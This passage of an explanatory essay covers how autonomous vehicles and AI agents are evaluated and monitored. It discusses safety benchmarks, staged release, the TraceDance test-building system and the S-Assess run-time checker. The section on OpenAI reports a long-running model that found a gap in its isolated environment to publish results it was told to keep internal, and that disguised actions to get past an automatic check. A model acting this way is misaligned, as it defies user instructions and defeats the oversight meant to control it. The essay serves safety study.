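Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a similar driver as a benchmark. It requires the government to write safety principles that aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall than there would otherwise be. Comparisons like Waymo's bear most directly on the second aim, because they measure what happens when automated cars replace ordinary drivers. Assessing the first aim requires a standard for careful driving, which crash statistics don't provide.

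The phrase echoes British traffic law, under which driving is careless if it falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver. Courts judge each drive on its facts and don't need a complete description of careful driving, just as a pilot can say that a particular turn was wrong without being able to list every correct one.

Engineers need exact numbers to test software against. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping provides some in its model of a competent and careful driver, which applies to situations such as another car cutting in. The modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking. At 60 kilometres per hour, the car travels about 19 metres in that time. The model covers only a few manoeuvres, and it doesn't cover how a careful driver would approach a school at the end of the school day.

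### A long-running agent at OpenAI

Companies that release general-purpose agents have no equivalent of crashes per mile, because the tasks vary so much, but they can still learn from what happens in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on difficult problems for very long periods without supervision. OpenAI let some staff use it under monitoring, and paused access after it misbehaved in ways that existing evaluations had not caught.

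OpenAI does not list those evaluations, but it says that tests designed for models that work for shorter periods may miss what a persistent model does. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case, it was told to share its results only inside the company, but the rules of the public benchmark it was working on called for posting them publicly. It spent an hour finding a gap in its isolated environment and then published the results. In another case, it disguised its actions so that an automatic check would not block them.

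The controls mostly judged actions one by one, but a series of acceptable actions can add up to something no user would have approved. Wallace's agent got the order wrong when it attacked the wingman before the leader, while OpenAI's model wrote in its reasoning that it was trying to get past the check.

OpenAI made four changes before restoring limited access:

- It wrote new evaluations based on the incidents.
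- It trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks, and found that this kept its behaviour acceptable for longer.
- It added a monitor that reviews the whole course of action and can pause the work and alert the user.
- It gave users a better view of what the model was doing and more control over it.

To test the monitor, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It also reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks after access resumed. OpenAI gave no counts, so outsiders can't calculate a failure rate. The evidence that the old tests missed something important is much stronger, because one clear incident is enough to establish that.

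### Releasing in stages

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove automated cars safe before release and that pilot studies might be an essential intermediate step. They also wanted regulations to change as evidence came in, with reviews scheduled from the start. OpenAI similarly recommends starting with a few monitored users and keeping the ability to pause.

Suppose an agent fails harmfully once in every 1,000 uses. It will usually pass 300 test cases, so its developers may well release it. If they release it to everyone at once and people use it a million times before anyone reacts, it will cause about 1,000 failures. If they first allow only 3,000 uses, they have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and should expect about three.

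This works only if someone notices the failures and the developers can tolerate the first few. Neither condition holds for an agent whose first mistake could kill hundreds of people. Pausing also doesn't undo what has already happened. OpenAI quickly withdrew the results that its model had published, but other people had already used them in their own work. Those results were useful, but if the model had leaked a password, people would likewise have been able to use it before OpenAI withdrew it.

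The first users may also differ from later ones. Staff at an AI company know what these agents tend to get wrong and may give clearer instructions than the public. Good results from one stage can justify moving to the next, but the developers have to start collecting results again whenever the conditions of use change. For Waymo, such changes would include a new city, heavy snow or a move onto freeways.

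### Turning failures into test cases

A failure in use gives developers a test case they didn't have to invent. In *TraceDance*, Min, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that builds such cases automatically from recordings of agents at work. They had 252,557 recorded sessions from two products, one for programming and one for general office and personal tasks.

A developer describes an unwanted behaviour in ordinary language, such as retrying a failed job without reading the error log. The system then works in four steps:

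1. A program searches the recordings for signs of the behaviour, such as an error followed by the same command.
2. A language model reads the likely matches and confirms which ones really show it.
3. The system cuts each recording just before the agent made the bad decision.
4. The model under test gets the recording up to that point and produces the next step. A panel of three language models scores this step from 0 to 5 against a rubric, and an average of 4 or more is a pass.

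The original agent's response is an example of what to avoid, and the rubric can accept several good alternatives. This avoids the problem edit distance had with correct sequences that were not recorded.

Min and colleagues built 107 sets of tests, with 4,125 cases in total, and gave them to nine models. The average pass rate was 26.7%. Models passed 67.9% of the cases that required a correctly formed command, but only 8.1% of those that required checking something before going on.

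Every case comes from a situation in which some agent had already gone wrong, so these failure rates don't apply to normal use. The passing standard is also strict. On average, about 38% of the failed responses showed the unwanted behaviour, while 57% avoided it but fell short of the rubric in some other way. Models therefore repeated the original mistake in roughly 28% of all cases, compared with the 73% they failed.

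Two people independently checked a sample of 100 cases, and both confirmed the unwanted behaviour in 84. They agreed less about whether the models' responses to those 84 passed or failed. Their verdicts matched 81% of the time, but they passed so few responses that most of this agreement would be expected by chance (kappa was only 0.31). Someone who failed every response would have agreed with them 83% of the time.

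The panel of language models agreed with the human annotators slightly better, at a kappa of 0.40, but was more lenient. A human annotator would have passed fewer than half of the responses the panel passed. Min and colleagues conclude that the automatic grading is about as reliable as human grading. That seems fair, but human grading is a weak standard here. The annotators' most common complaint about the rubrics was unclear boundaries between neighbouring scores, which may explain part of the disagreement.

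The cases are also open-loop: the system grades a single step and never carries it out. A model therefore fails if it makes a poor first move that it would have corrected a minute later, and passes if it starts well but would later go wrong. The system finds only behaviours that leave visible signs in the recordings and that somebody has thought to ask about. If an agent invents a plausible number and nobody notices, the failure won't become a test case.

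Developers who have used recorded cases to improve an agent need new ones from later recordings to test it. OpenAI reports that improving its model on evaluations built from real incidents led to safer behaviour in use. This is encouraging, though OpenAI gives no figures.

### Checking during operation

Developers can also check an agent's choices while it works and block bad ones before they do harm. Wallace built S-Assess, a library of 62 rules for agents written in Soar, for this purpose. It intervenes after the agent ranks its options but before the agent chooses one.

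S-Assess keeps a tree of the goals and actions the agent has pursued so far, and compares it with a simple model of acceptable behaviour. Suppose a simulated pilot is engaging two enemy aircraft, and the model requires him to destroy the leader before the wingman. The agent's options, in its order of preference, are to attack the wingman, attack the leader or fly to the next waypoint.

1. S-Assess adds "attack the wingman" to the tree as if the agent had chosen it. This breaks the required order, so S-Assess rejects the option.
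2. It tries "attack the leader", which fits the model, and accepts it.
3. It tries "fly to the next waypoint". The model does not include this as part of engaging the enemy, so S-Assess rejects it.
4. The agent chooses its favourite among the options that are left, which here is to attack the leader.

The agent still uses its own preferences to choose between acceptable options, so the model doesn't have to contain everything a pilot knows. If S-Assess rejects every option, the agent can choose not to act, fall back on more general knowledge or ask a person.

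Wallace prefers to put the check inside the agent. An outside monitor with access only to actions may detect an error too late to prevent it, while an internal one also has access to what the agent intends to do. But S-Assess shares the agent's working memory, and nothing stops the agent from overwriting the model. Wallace planned to fix this with a read-only connection. The weakness is minor for a program that might overwrite the model by accident, but it would matter much more for an agent like OpenAI's, which looked for ways around its restrictions.

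Wallace tested the library on a toy agent with six actions for getting, preparing and eating food. The agent proposed these actions in any order and could repeat them, for example by preheating the oven again and again. He wrote six different models of how to do the task and ran the agent 50 times with each. The agent's behaviour always fitted the model it was given. This verifies that the library enforces the model it receives, but doesn't show that the model is right.

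The model is a partial specification, so it brings back many of the problems that made testing necessary. Wallace uses a slightly modified version of the goal-hierarchy model from behaviour bounding, which missed all the errors in two of the six urban combat families. A check during operation could miss the same kinds of error.

The opposite mistake, a false alarm, is worse during operation than in the laboratory. Suppose the engine fails while the pilot is engaging the enemy, and no expert had to make an emergency landing during the recordings. The model doesn't include landing as part of an engagement, so S-Assess would reject it. This would waste a few minutes of a developer's time in a test, but could cause a crash in a real aircraft.

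OpenAI's monitor looks for signs that the agent is getting around a user's constraint or a safety boundary, rather than comparing the agent with a fixed tree of goals. The user still has to state the constraint, and somebody has to decide where the boundary lies, but this is much easier than specifying the whole task. For example, a user who forbids an agent to publish anything doesn't have to explain how to do the research. Run-time checks are probably most useful for enforcing limits of this kind.

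The monitor can also be wrong. Suppose an agent misbehaves in one of every 1,000 sessions, and the monitor catches 90% of these cases but also interrupts 2% of harmless sessions. In 10,000 sessions, it will raise about nine true alarms and 200 false ones. Users who have dismissed 20 false alarms in a row may well dismiss a real one too. OpenAI's first version was deliberately cautious, and the company has since been adjusting it to interrupt people less. When the monitor pauses a session, the user must decide whether to let the agent continue without a written standard for what it should have done.
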